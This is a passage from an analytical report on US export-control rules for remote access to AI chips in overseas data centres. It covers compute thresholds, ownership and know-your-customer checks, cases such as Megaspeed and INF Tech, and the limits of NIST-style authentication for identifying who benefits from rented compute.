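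Next, suppose that one restricted customer uses 500 H100s for twelve hours during the day and 900 for twelve hours at night. On average it uses 700, or 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. At night it uses 14.2 million TPP.

Aggregate TPP is a sum over chips and has no averaging period, so read literally, the customer has access to more than 12,000,000 TPP every night, and even one hour would be enough. The meaning of "access" is also unclear, because cloud contracts often let a customer call up additional machines when it needs them. If the contract allows 900 chips but the customer has never used more than 500, the operator has arguably already provided access to 900. The simplest protection is a technical cap that prevents a restricted customer from holding more than 757 H100s at any moment, at least if the operator has no other restricted customers.

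BIS has mostly settled how the control applies to a permitted customer that trains a model for a restricted company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the preamble extends the control to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them or provides models to one. If Merbau's five hundred machines had eight H100s each, they would supply 63.3 million TPP, more than five times the threshold. The use would need a licence, even though neither Merbau nor its client in Dubai is restricted. As always, the requirement would apply only if someone making the export or transfer knew about the company in Shenzhen.

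BIS leaves open how to count the capacity of a customer with many clients. For example, a European company might rent 5,000 H100s, or 79.2 million TPP, and use 200 of them, or 3.2 million TPP, to train a model for a Chinese client. The operator needs a licence if the company's entire capacity counts, but not if only the chips working for the client count. The words "to or for" restricted companies support counting only the 200.

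That approach is hard to apply to a company that only provides a model. The European company might train one chatbot for everybody and sell subscriptions to a few Chinese offices. It would then be providing a model to restricted companies, but no chips would have been used to train it specifically for them. A literal reading of the preamble could make the entire training run a restricted use because of those subscriptions. A narrower reading would count only the chips used to answer the Chinese offices' questions, and the operator would have to get that number from its customer.

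### After the chips are in place

For transactions from 19 November 2026 onwards, a supplier that ships covered chips without a licence must warn the recipient in writing. According to National Law Review, the notice must state that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's authorisation, and that the recipient has to follow the know-your-customer guidance in the EAR. An operator that received its servers in 2024 has no such notice, but the rule still applies if it starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold.

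This change of use does not require new hardware. An operator that already rents 700 H100s to a restricted company crosses the threshold when it assigns the company another 58 idle ones. The change can also happen without the operator doing anything, for example if a Chinese company buys a Singaporean tenant with 2,000 H100s. An operator that checks ownership only when it opens an account would not notice that the tenant now has a Chinese parent.

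BIS makes "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" responsible for obtaining the licence. These are often different companies. The owner may be an investment vehicle that has no contact with the tenants, and a reseller may be the only company that knows who they are. The preamble lists the possible applicants but not which of them should apply first, so the parties will presumably have to settle this in their contracts.

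Operators that were serving restricted companies before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The 90 days run from publication on 19 November, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. Katten warn their clients not to count from 16 November, when BIS released the text, which would give 14 February. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that operators must have the licence by the deadline, not just have applied for it, so they depend on BIS to decide in time.

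The deadline applies to operators that supply a "significant volume" of computing power, which BIS does not define. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect that this includes anything over 12 million TPP, and WilmerHale reads the term in much the same way. This seems right, because a lower threshold would subject existing arrangements to stricter terms than new ones.

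BIS will review applications case by case, and the EAR's usual licence exceptions do not apply. Case-by-case review is more lenient than the presumption of denial that BIS applies to direct sales of most advanced chips to restricted companies, so a Chinese company is more likely to be allowed to rent a cluster in Johor than to buy the same one. BIS could approve the rental with conditions, such as a cap on the number of chips or regular reports on their use.

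The section also lets BIS impose a licence requirement by telling a company, individually or through a change to the regulations, that specified items present an unacceptable risk of being put to the restricted use. BIS can use this power when it has intelligence about a particular data centre and does not want to wait for the supplier to work out the facts.

### The exception for recommender systems

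Section 744.24 does not require a licence if the data centre supplies computing power to the restricted companies only for "commercial recommender systems". These are tools that rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters commercially because recommendations are a large part of what online retailers and social media companies use AI chips for.

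As Holland & Knight quote it, the definition covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. A shopping app that ranks shoes by a customer's past purchases would fall under the exception, but not if the same system also writes the shoes' descriptions.

To use the exception, the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, including the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it performed. The report records what the supplier was told, but finding out what the chips are doing is much harder, because the same H100s can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model at night. If the customer rents whole machines and administers them itself, the operator would see heavy use of the hardware during either task. Power and network measurements might suggest a difference, but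 they would not prove that the customer did only one or the other.

BIS has also contradicted itself about existing arrangements. Katten points out that under the preamble, operators that already serve recommender systems can continue for 90 days before they need a licence, but under the section itself, the licence requirement does not apply to them. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its preamble. Katten still recommends that companies confirm the exception is available before they rely on it, which is sensible advice for those that might otherwise not find out until after 17 February.

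### The older control and its 50% test

Section 744.23 is the 2023 control that, according to BIS, already covered some rentals. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. Most companies took "an entity" to mean the company that received the chips.

The preamble to the new rule gives the phrase a wider meaning. As Holland & Knight report, BIS now says that chips are also "for" a restricted company if the company bought them, directly or through others, or if it remotely used more than half of the data centre's total computing power. This is a test of the company's share of the data centre, where § 744.24 uses an absolute amount, so the two sections can give different answers. The following examples assume that the supplier knows about the rental when it ships the chips:

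| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one restricted company | Share | Aggregate TPP rented | Licence under § 744.23? | Licence under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 6.3 million | No | No |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 63.3 million | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% | 95.0 million | Yes | Yes |

A small data centre that depends on one Chinese tenant can therefore need a licence although it is well below the new threshold.

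Nvidia's reported instruction to its cloud partners, that at least 51% of their services go to non-Chinese firms, closely matches this older test. A partner that follows it cannot supply more than half of its capacity to Chinese customers in total. But the instruction does not keep the partner below the new threshold. A partner with 10,000 H100s could give 4,900 to Chinese customers and comply with the reported instruction, while supplying 77.6 million TPP, more than six times the amount that triggers § 744.24. The 51% may also be measured differently from BIS's share, which is a share of one data centre's computing power.

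National Law Review calls BIS's reading retroactive because it would outlaw rentals that took place years before BIS published the 50% test. BIS answers that nothing has changed, because according to the preamble the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" cases where the restricted company receives the chips. If that is right, the companies misread the regulation and BIS has corrected them. But the 2023 text did not mention a percentage, and BIS's advisory opinions suggested otherwise. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past deployments as contestable.

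Both sides can cite guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued that May. The Bureau reminded exporters that the licence requirement for chips "for" restricted companies remained in force, and told genuine data centre operators that they did not have to cease ongoing use. This assurance covered only operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR, and the two sides dispute whether renting to a Chinese tenant meets that condition. An operator with a large Chinese tenant could still easily have taken the assurance as permission to carry on.

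The dispute matters now because BIS says that companies that have violated the older control should submit a voluntary self-disclosure. For example, an operator that has rented 60% of its chips to a Chinese company since 2024 may want a licence by February. By applying, it would disclose the arrangement to BIS, which could treat the same facts as evidence of two years of violations. Katten advises companies to speak to a lawyer before they disclose anything.

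### The licence requirement for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose the five because it sees a high risk that someone there will divert chips to prohibited users. The requirement has no minimum, so even one server needs a licence. BIS can add more countries.

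BIS will review these applications case by case too. It will consider US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how much the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. An operator's chances therefore depend partly on what its government does. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could proceed under the previous rules if they arrived within 30 days.

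The exemption for recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent applies only if the supplier reports each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the report must contain the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product and its classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can use these reports to keep a register of which company received which chips, but it would still have to ask the operator how much of the chips' capacity went to each customer in later months.

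The exemption covers only the five-country requirement. An American cloud company that opens a data centre in Johor can bring in its chips without a licence if the supplier files the monthly reports, but the company still needs a licence under § 744.24 before it rents 758 H100s to Alibaba. A Malaysian competitor there needs a licence for its first server, even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals.

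## Finding out who the customer is and who owns it

Two tenants can rent identical machines in Johor, and the operator may need a US licence to serve one but not the other, because only one is a restricted company. To tell them apart, the operator has to find out where each tenant has its headquarters and who ultimately owns it.

Suppose Tembusu, an invented AI company headquartered in Singapore, asks for 200 servers with eight H100s each. The 1,600 chips add up to 25.3 million TPP, more than twice the threshold in § 744.24. Two Chinese citizens who live in Singapore founded Tembusu and own 15% each. An investment fund in Shenzhen owns 40%, and Singaporean investors own the remaining 30%.

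### What each document can prove

A know-your-customer check on Tembusu takes several steps. Much of the evidence comes from Tembusu itself.

| Step | Usual evidence | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Certificate of incorporation | The company registrar in Singapore |
| Authorised representative | Passport, with a board resolution or power of attorney | The state that issued the passport, and Tembusu's directors |
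| Directors and shareholders | Registry extract | Tembusu, which files the details that the registrar publishes |
| Beneficial owners | Ownership chart, registers for each company in the chain, signed declaration | Tembusu and its shareholders |
| Ultimate parent | Group accounts | The parent company and its auditor |
| Screening | Government lists of restricted parties | The governments that publish the lists |
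| Source of payment | Bank details, records of loans and investments | The bank, lenders and investors |
| Stated purpose | Questionnaire or signed statement of use | Tembusu alone |

The registrar can confirm that Tembusu exists, but mostly relies on companies to file correct details about their shareholders. The extract would list the Shenzhen fund and its 40% stake, but not the fund's investors. The operator therefore has to look for the fund's own records in China, and perhaps then for those of a Cayman Islands company that invested in the fund. The operator is trying to identify the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer behind any intermediate companies.

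The operator cannot search every register. For example, only public authorities can search the Singapore government's register of the people who control companies. The operator will often have to accept a declaration signed by the customer. This may allow the operator to cancel the contract if the declaration turns out to be false, but it does not help the operator discover that.

The passport and board resolution show that a real person has Tembusu's permission to sign the contract. They don't identify who will later use the machines, since that depends on who has the login credentials.

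Screening means comparing names with official lists. The main US one is the Consolidated Screening List. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) notes that the list contains only named parties, so a search for "Tembusu" would find nothing even if the Shenzhen fund were on it. The operator has to identify each owner and then search for them too. A company with no match may still be restricted under the remote-access rule, because most companies in China are on no US list.

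Payment is a useful check on the other answers because the bank has its own records. If a company in Shenzhen pays Tembusu's bills, the operator should ask what that company gets in return. But if the Shenzhen company pays Tembusu and Tembusu pays the operator, the operator sees only Tembusu's payment and would need Tembusu's accounts or contracts to learn of the other.

The customer's stated purpose is the weakest evidence. Tembusu might write that it wants to train a translation model for its own products, and this might be true at the time but stop being true within months.

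The other answers can also go out of date. If the Singaporean investors sold half their shares to the Shenzhen fund, the fund's stake would rise to 55%, and Tembusu would probably become a restricted company even though it hadn't moved. The operator could require Tembusu to report such a change, and could recheck the register every few months in case Tembusu doesn't.

### When a company counts as Chinese

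Even if every document is accurate and complete, the operator still has to decide whether Tembusu counts as Chinese, and the answer depends on the test used.

| Test | What it looks at | Result for Tembusu |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Where the company registered | Singaporean |
| Headquarters | Where its management runs it | Singaporean |
| Ultimate parent | The company at the top of the ownership chain | No majority owner, so probably no parent |
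| 50% ownership | Whether the relevant owners hold at least half | Not covered, with the fund at 40% |
| Control without a majority | Voting rights, board seats and vetoes | Possibly Chinese |

A company's place of incorporation is easy to check but has little to do with who runs or benefits from it. The location of its headquarters is more informative. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the existing chip controls apply based on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, wherever the company operates. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is therefore restricted, even if all its staff work in Singapore.

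The registered address is only a starting point for working out where a customer is headquartered. If Tembusu's founders ran it from an office in Shenzhen and used the Singapore address to collect post, the operator would have good reason to conclude that Tembusu was headquartered in China.

Tembusu has its headquarters in Singapore, and no shareholder owns more than half of it. So it is probably not restricted under the wording of § 744.24, which refers to headquarters and ultimate parents.

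Holland & Knight quote the note on what suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers as covering "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in a restricted country. The quoted words set no minimum stake, so the operator should record the fund's 40% and disclose it to its chip supplier. The stake does not by itself mean that Tembusu needs to be treated as restricted, because the operator has to ask about more companies than the licence requirement covers.

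Jones Day, however, describe the licence requirement itself as covering entities that persons in restricted countries own or control. Holland & Knight more cautiously write that the note appears to bring control into the meaning of "ultimate parent". If the fund has the right to appoint three of Tembusu's five directors, Tembusu would be restricted and its 1,600 chips would need a licence under the broad reading, which counts control, but not under the narrow one.

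The narrow reading is closer to the text, since a note about what suppliers should ask is an odd place to expand the licence requirement. But the broad reading is also plausible, because international accounting standards define a parent by control, and a company can control another with less than half its shares. An operator that found such an appointment right would be wise to ask BIS before renting out the chips. To find it, the operator would need the shareholders' agreement, which is usually private.

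The note refers to persons "located in" a restricted country, so the founders' Chinese citizenship does not count while they live in Singapore. If one of them moved to Shenzhen, that founder and the fund, both located in China, would together own 55% of Tembusu. It is unclear whether this would make Tembusu restricted, because the two might be unconnected and neither would be its parent.

### The suspended 50% rule

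Companies sometimes confuse these tests with BIS's Affiliates Rule, also known as the 50% rule. That rule would extend the restrictions on owners on certain US restriction lists, above all the Entity List, to any foreign company in which they hold at least 50%, directly or indirectly. A Chinese owner that is on none of the lists does not count towards the 50%.

The rule would add stakes together. In an example from The National Law Review, two parties on the Entity List with stakes of 30% and 20% would together reach the threshold. If the Shenzhen fund were on the Entity List, the rule would still not cover Tembusu unless a second listed company bought another 10%. The fund's right to appoint directors would make no difference, because the rule depends on ownership, not control.

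The Affiliates Rule is not in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on 30 September 2025 and suspended it that November for a year (BIS, 2025). BIS then extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 without changing the rule's text (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). The reason appears to be diplomatic. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension to a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth mineral exports.

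If BIS takes no further action, the rule will return in January. The suspension doesn't affect the remote-access rule.

### Where the idea of checking cloud customers came from

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposed that sellers of AI computing power identify their customers, as banks have had to do for decades. An executive order from January 2021 had already authorised identity checks on cloud customers, but its purpose was to catch hackers. Egan and Heim wanted to find out who was developing the most capable AI models, and to close the gap in export controls that let customers rent computing power they could not buy.

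Egan and Heim proposed that the US government set a threshold of computing power and adjust it over time so that ordinary customers stayed below it. Providers would check customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, since a provider can limit a customer's computing power and cut it off at any time, while a seller can't recall a delivered chip. They also recommended that the United States seek agreement with other countries.

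In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for US providers of infrastructure as a service, such as bare-metal and virtual machines. According to *Cloud Services Compliance* (Bombach, Brennan and colleagues, 2024), each provider would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, sources of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses from which they used the account. The provider would have had to verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief about who the customer and its beneficial owners were, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used.

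The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer, or exercises "substantial control" over it. Tembusu's founders own only 15% each, but if they run the company, they would probably count as beneficial owners because they control it.

The fund, which owns 40% of Tembusu, is harder to assess. Suppose one investor owns 60% of the fund. Her indirect share of Tembusu is 60% of 40%, or 24%, just under the threshold. But if her majority lets her direct the fund, she controls its entire 40% stake and is clearly over the threshold. A provider that only multiplied percentages would miss her. Bombach and colleagues also warned that it was unclear how companies should interpret "substantial control".

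The same duties would have applied to foreign resellers. If an Indonesian company opened an account with an American provider and resold part of the capacity, it would need its own identification programme, and the American provider would have to ensure it had one. The Commerce Department could demand a copy of that programme within ten calendar days. Rapa (2024), in *Proposed rules may lead to increased compliance requirements ahead*, explains that this was meant to make up for how little US providers may know about a reseller's customers. However, the copy would describe only how the reseller checks its customers, not the results of those checks.

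Providers would also have had 15 days to report a foreign customer once they learned it had trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. They could have applied for an exemption from the identification programme if they had a good enough system for deterring abuse.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December 2026. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports, but not the 2021 order behind the identity checks, which he had signed.

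The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since relied more on controls over chips. Its *AI Diffusion Rule*, now repealed, included a red flag for companies that provide infrastructure as a service, and its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made customer checks a condition of certain chip sales to China. The remote-access rule extended such checks to data centres around the world, including ones that no American company runs. This closes the largest gap in the 2024 proposal. But the new rule is less demanding in one respect, because BIS asks for "sufficient information" about ownership and control, whereas the 2024 proposal specified which details to collect and how long to keep them.

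### A Malaysian company with a Chinese customer behind it

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a data centre there. The engineers returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including a model's parameters. Mint, which republished the Wall Street Journal's investigation, does not name the developer or the data centre. The account relies on people involved in the work and on a document from the Malaysian company register.

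The developer had first rented from the data centre in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began to audit the users of their chips more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian entity. The two companies thought this might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

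The registry extract could show that the Malaysian company existed and who its directors were, but not who owned the holding company. To find that out, anyone checking the customer would have had to ask for the holding company's shareholders at the beneficial-owner step, or follow the chain of ownership to the ultimate parent. A review of the account might also have helped, because an existing customer had just started to contract through a new company.

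The data centre did not need any of this, because it already knew whom it was dealing with. Nvidia and its vendors lacked that information. Under the remote-access rule, suppliers still depend heavily on data centres to check their own paying tenants. A supplier could ask for the ownership documents as well as the operator's conclusion, which would at least show where the chain of ownership stopped.

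Nobody has publicly established that the rental was unlawful. It took place before BIS's guidance of May 2025, when the old advisory opinions on renting were still in effect. Mint reports that the layers of intermediaries make it hard to tell whether anyone broke US rules. Whether BIS's new interpretation of its 2023 control would cover the rental depends on how much of the data centre the developer used and what the chip supplier knew.

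If each server had eight H100s, the 300 servers would supply about 38 million TPP. The same rental today would need a licence under § 744.24.

### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech's case involved a longer supply chain, but the customer was easier to identify. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, again drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes INF Tech as a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The company gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Jakarta.

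Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 GB200 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* adds that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found a customer for them, INF Tech.

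PC Gamer also writes that the chips reached China. This seems to be a mistake, or a loose description of remote use, since Tom's Hardware reports that they are with an operator in Jakarta. The difference matters because shipping the chips to China would have needed a licence.

The headquarters step alone would have identified INF Tech as a Chinese company, and there is no sign that anyone hid its identity. The obstacle to stopping the rental was legal. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was permitted, which was consistent with BIS's published position on renting.

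BIS's new account of the 2023 control makes this less certain. If Indosat ordered the racks because INF Tech wanted them, BIS might argue that Aivres exported them on INF Tech's behalf. Indosat could answer that it bought them for its own rental business. BIS would also have to show that Aivres knew about the arrangement, and perhaps that INF Tech used more than half of the data centre's computing power. Section 744.24 would not require BIS to prove the last point, because the 32 racks total 82.9 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold.

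Ownership checks should cover the seller too. Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2023, owns a third of the parent company of Aivres, the seller. Even if the Affiliates Rule were in force, it would not extend Inspur's restrictions to Aivres, because Inspur's stake is below the rule's 50% threshold and the rule excludes US companies.

### Megaspeed's owners and its users

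Investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, sent Nvidia chips to China, which would be illegal without a licence. They separately suspect that it used chips in South-East Asia to serve Chinese customers remotely. According to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of a New York Times investigation, the remote service was not necessarily illegal, but it could have been if Megaspeed's suppliers shipped the chips on behalf of Chinese companies.

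Company records contain partial information about ownership. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that Megaspeed registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023. Its only shareholder is Swiftdata, a Singapore company formed in October 2023. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors, created Megaspeed as an offshore unit.

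Znews reports that Nvidia says Megaspeed's owners and managers are outside China and that it has no Chinese shareholders. This could be true even if the reports about its origin are too, since a company can change owners. A current registry extract shows Swiftdata as the owner. An older extract would show Megaspeed's former name, and a careful supplier would then ask who sold Megaspeed to Swiftdata, who owns Swiftdata, and whether 7Road kept any influence.

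Megaspeed's funding also raised questions. Khaleej Times reports that the company's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while it recorded less than $1 million in cash spent on investing activities. Lenders or suppliers might have financed the equipment, or customers might have paid in advance. Fast growth with outside funding is common among companies that rent out AI chips, so the figures don't prove anything improper, but they are a good reason to find out who provided the money.

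CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* describes Megaspeed's nearly empty headquarters and an Australian subsidiary whose listed director was a newspaper vendor. It also puts purchases by Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliate at $4.8 billion over three years. A supplier who visited the offices would have had reason to look further, but would not have learned where the chips were or who was using them.

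The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024. In June 2025, US and Singaporean officials checked the company on site, and Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but US authorities had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026. Global News reports that Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps on to another country. Megaspeed denies involvement in illegal trade, and Nvidia has said that its own visits to the company's sites found no evidence of diversion. The Commerce Department later put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts the company's supplies but is not a court's finding of guilt.

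Identifying all of Megaspeed's shareholders would settle only part of the case, because a company with no Chinese owners can still rent all of its machines to Chinese customers. Megaspeed's suppliers would also have needed to see its customer files and know whether the companies listed there were the ones using the machines.

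## Authenticating the person or program that connects

A customer file describes the company that signed the contract. Each time someone connects, the operator also has to authenticate them (check their credentials) before letting them use that company's account.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes this process and grades its strength in SP 800-63-4, the current edition of its digital identity guidelines. NIST wrote the guidelines for US federal agencies, but an operator in Johor can adopt them voluntarily, and a chip supplier could make them a condition of sale.

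### What happens when a session opens

Take the engineer from Hanoi who works on the five hundred machines that Merbau Compute, the invented Singapore company, rents in Johor. If the operator manages her login itself, the process has five steps:

1. Someone checks that she is a real person and the one she claims to be, for example by comparing her face with her passport photo. This is identity proofing.
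2. She registers a credential. Suppose it is a hardware key, a small device that generates a private key and a matching public key. The private key stays in the device, and the public key goes into her account record.
3. When she logs in, the server sends the device a new random number. The device signs the number with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key. An eavesdropper cannot reuse an old signature, because the number is different each time.
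4. The server looks up what her account may do, such as start jobs on up to five hundred machines. This is authorisation.
5. The server issues a token, a piece of data that is valid for perhaps an hour. Her software attaches it to every later request, so she doesn't have to use the key each time.

Only the first step involves her passport. Each later login shows that someone controls the key from the second step, so NIST describes a successful login as reasonable assurance that the user is the same one as last time. The token proves even less, since many tokens work for anyone who has a copy, which is a good reason to make them expire quickly.

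### Levels of assurance

NIST grades enrolment and login separately. Its *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets out what an applicant must show at enrolment, and its *Authentication Assurance Levels* covers logins. An authentication factor is something the user knows (such as a password), has (such as a device) or is (such as a fingerprint).

| Level | Identity proofing at enrolment (IAL) | Authentication at login (AAL) |
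|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece of identity evidence | One factor, with a new login at least every 30 days |
| 2 | Two pieces of evidence, or one whose digital signature the checker can verify | Two factors, with a new login every 24 hours or after an hour without activity |
| 3 | An attended session at a physical site, including a biometric | Two factors, one of them a key that nobody can copy off its device, with a new login every 12 hours or after 15 minutes without activity |

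NIST allows pseudonymous accounts even at AAL3, its highest authentication level, so an operator can be very confident that the same person has returned without knowing who that person is.

Even IAL3 would identify the engineer only as an individual. The enrolment volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) defines identity proofing as linking an online user to a real-life person, and explicitly excludes organisations. NIST also says the guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication. But the remote-access rule restricts companies, and for most of a training run the user of a rented cluster is usually a program. An operator could therefore meet the highest NIST levels without checking either the company or the program.

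### What each credential shows

| Credential or signal | What a successful check shows | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Whoever connected knows the password | Several people share it, or someone stole it |
| Hardware key | Whoever connected has the use of the registered device | The owner lent it, or is logging in for somebody else |
| Device certificate | The connecting machine has the private key that matches the certificate | Anyone could be at the keyboard |
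| Service account | A program has the secret registered to the account | The program could be working for any client |
| Federated login | The tenant's own identity system vouched for the user | The tenant described the user wrongly |
| Network address | The last visible connection came from this address | The user is in another country |

A hardware key keeps out thieves much better than a password does. A criminal who tricks the engineer into typing her password on a fake website can then use that password from anywhere. The same trick fails with a well-designed key because the key's signature is valid only for the real site.

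But a tenant that serves a hidden client may want other people to use its account. NIST makes users responsible for not sharing their credentials and warns that "very few technical controls" can detect deliberate sharing. A key that nobody can copy makes sharing less convenient, because whoever logs in needs the device that holds it, though the key's owner can still log in and do what someone else asks.

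A device certificate is a signed file that links a public key to a name, such as "Merbau laptop 12". An operator can use certificates to refuse connections from machines that Merbau has not registered. However, if Merbau issues the certificates itself, it can put any name on them.

A network address is easy to collect, but it is the weakest evidence in the table. The operator can look up the address's probable country in a database. If the connection passes through a company gateway or a commercial relay, though, the operator sees its address instead of the user's. This is often innocent, since many international companies send all their staff's traffic through one office. NIST lets a service treat an unexpected location as a sign of possible fraud and make further checks, but the location cannot replace an authentication factor.

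Even an accurate location would not show where the user's company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. An engineer at a Shenzhen company might log in from Singapore. The four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 would presumably have connected from a Malaysian address, if they used a network at all.

Addresses are more useful for checking what a customer has said. Suppose Merbau tells the operator that all its users work in Singapore and Hanoi, but its logins come from Shenzhen for three months. The operator should ask why. If the operator ignores the discrepancy, BIS might later argue that it knew about the restricted use.

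### When the tenant checks its own users

Large tenants usually prefer to manage their users themselves. With federated login, the operator relies on Merbau's identity system to authenticate Merbau's users. The two companies first agree on terms and exchange cryptographic keys. When the engineer logs in to Merbau's system, it sends the operator a signed statement, called an assertion, such as "user 4471 belongs to the training team and logged in at 09:02." The operator checks the signature and opens a session without needing to see her passport or know her name.

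This arrangement makes sense because Merbau knows when a contractor leaves and can close her access to every service at once. The operator also does not have to store identity documents for hundreds of people it has never met.

NIST distinguishes between an assertion that is enough by itself and one that the user must present together with her own authenticator. The second kind protects against someone who steals the assertion. In both cases, the operator relies on Merbau to identify the user.

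Bare-metal rental leaves even more of the authentication to the tenant, because Merbau can create accounts on the machines without telling the operator. The operator might authenticate only the two or three people who order and restart machines through its website. The engineer could work on the cluster for months without using the operator's login system. If Merbau rented through a reseller, the operator might not even authenticate Merbau.

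An operator's contract could require Merbau to check every user at IAL2 and include each user's name and employer in the assertion. NIST already expects an identity service that offers several ways of reaching IAL2 to record which one it used and make that record available to the services that rely on it. The operator could then hold Merbau responsible for what it states about each user. But a valid signature would show only that Merbau made those statements, not that they are true.

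### Programs that run for weeks

The usual login limits are impractical for a long training run. At AAL3, someone would have to log in every 12 hours, or at least 180 times over a 90-day run. Merbau would instead create a service account, which is an account for a program, and let the program obtain new tokens automatically.

If each token lasts an hour, the program obtains 2,160 of them over the 90 days. Each renewal shows that a program still has access to the same credential. No person takes part in the renewals, and the engineer who started the run may have left the agency in the second week. Short-lived tokens limit the damage if someone steals one, but the operator learns nothing more from them about the people behind the job.

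AI agents make this harder, because an agent can decide for itself which jobs to start. It might run an experiment, read the results and request another hundred machines while the engineer using it sleeps. If it uses her credentials, the operator cannot tell its actions from hers. It is better to give each agent its own credential, with a chip limit, an expiry date and the name of the person responsible for the agent.

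Some tokens can identify both an agent and the user on whose behalf it acts. Here, "on behalf of" refers only to another user in the same account system. But BIS is concerned with computing power supplied "to or for" a restricted company, which may have no user in that system.

### Whether stronger authentication would reveal the beneficiary

Suppose the operator in Johor demands the highest levels from everyone who works on Merbau's machines. The engineer shows her passport in person and uses a hardware key, and every program has its own credential with a named person responsible for it.

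This would make people more accountable for what happens within Merbau's account. If a job broke the contract, the operator could trace it to the engineer and ask her about it, and Merbau would find it harder to blame an intruder. If BIS licensed the rental on condition that only certain staff used it, the operator could enforce that condition at login, at least on machines where it controls the accounts.

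But the operator would still not learn about the company in Shenzhen, because that company never logs in. Authentication can detect when the person who connects is not the person on the account, but here the engineer is who she says she is, and Merbau has authorised her.

A stricter login doesn't help an operator identify tenants that secretly work for restricted companies. Suppose five of an operator's 100 tenants do, and the operator starts to require hardware keys. All 100 tenants pass, because they all have real staff who can use a key. The operator's best estimate of the chance that any tenant that passes works for a restricted company is still 5%. To change that estimate, the operator needs a test that the five would be more likely to fail than the others, such as a request for their client contracts.

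Strong authentication is more useful when a restricted company uses other people's accounts directly. Hardware keys could shut out a company that relies on stolen passwords. If the company instead relies on many accounts under false names, better identity proofing would make each one more expensive to create.

### Evidence from proxy accounts

Providers of finished AI models have already faced large-scale use of false accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used its model Claude to help train their own models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but it counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

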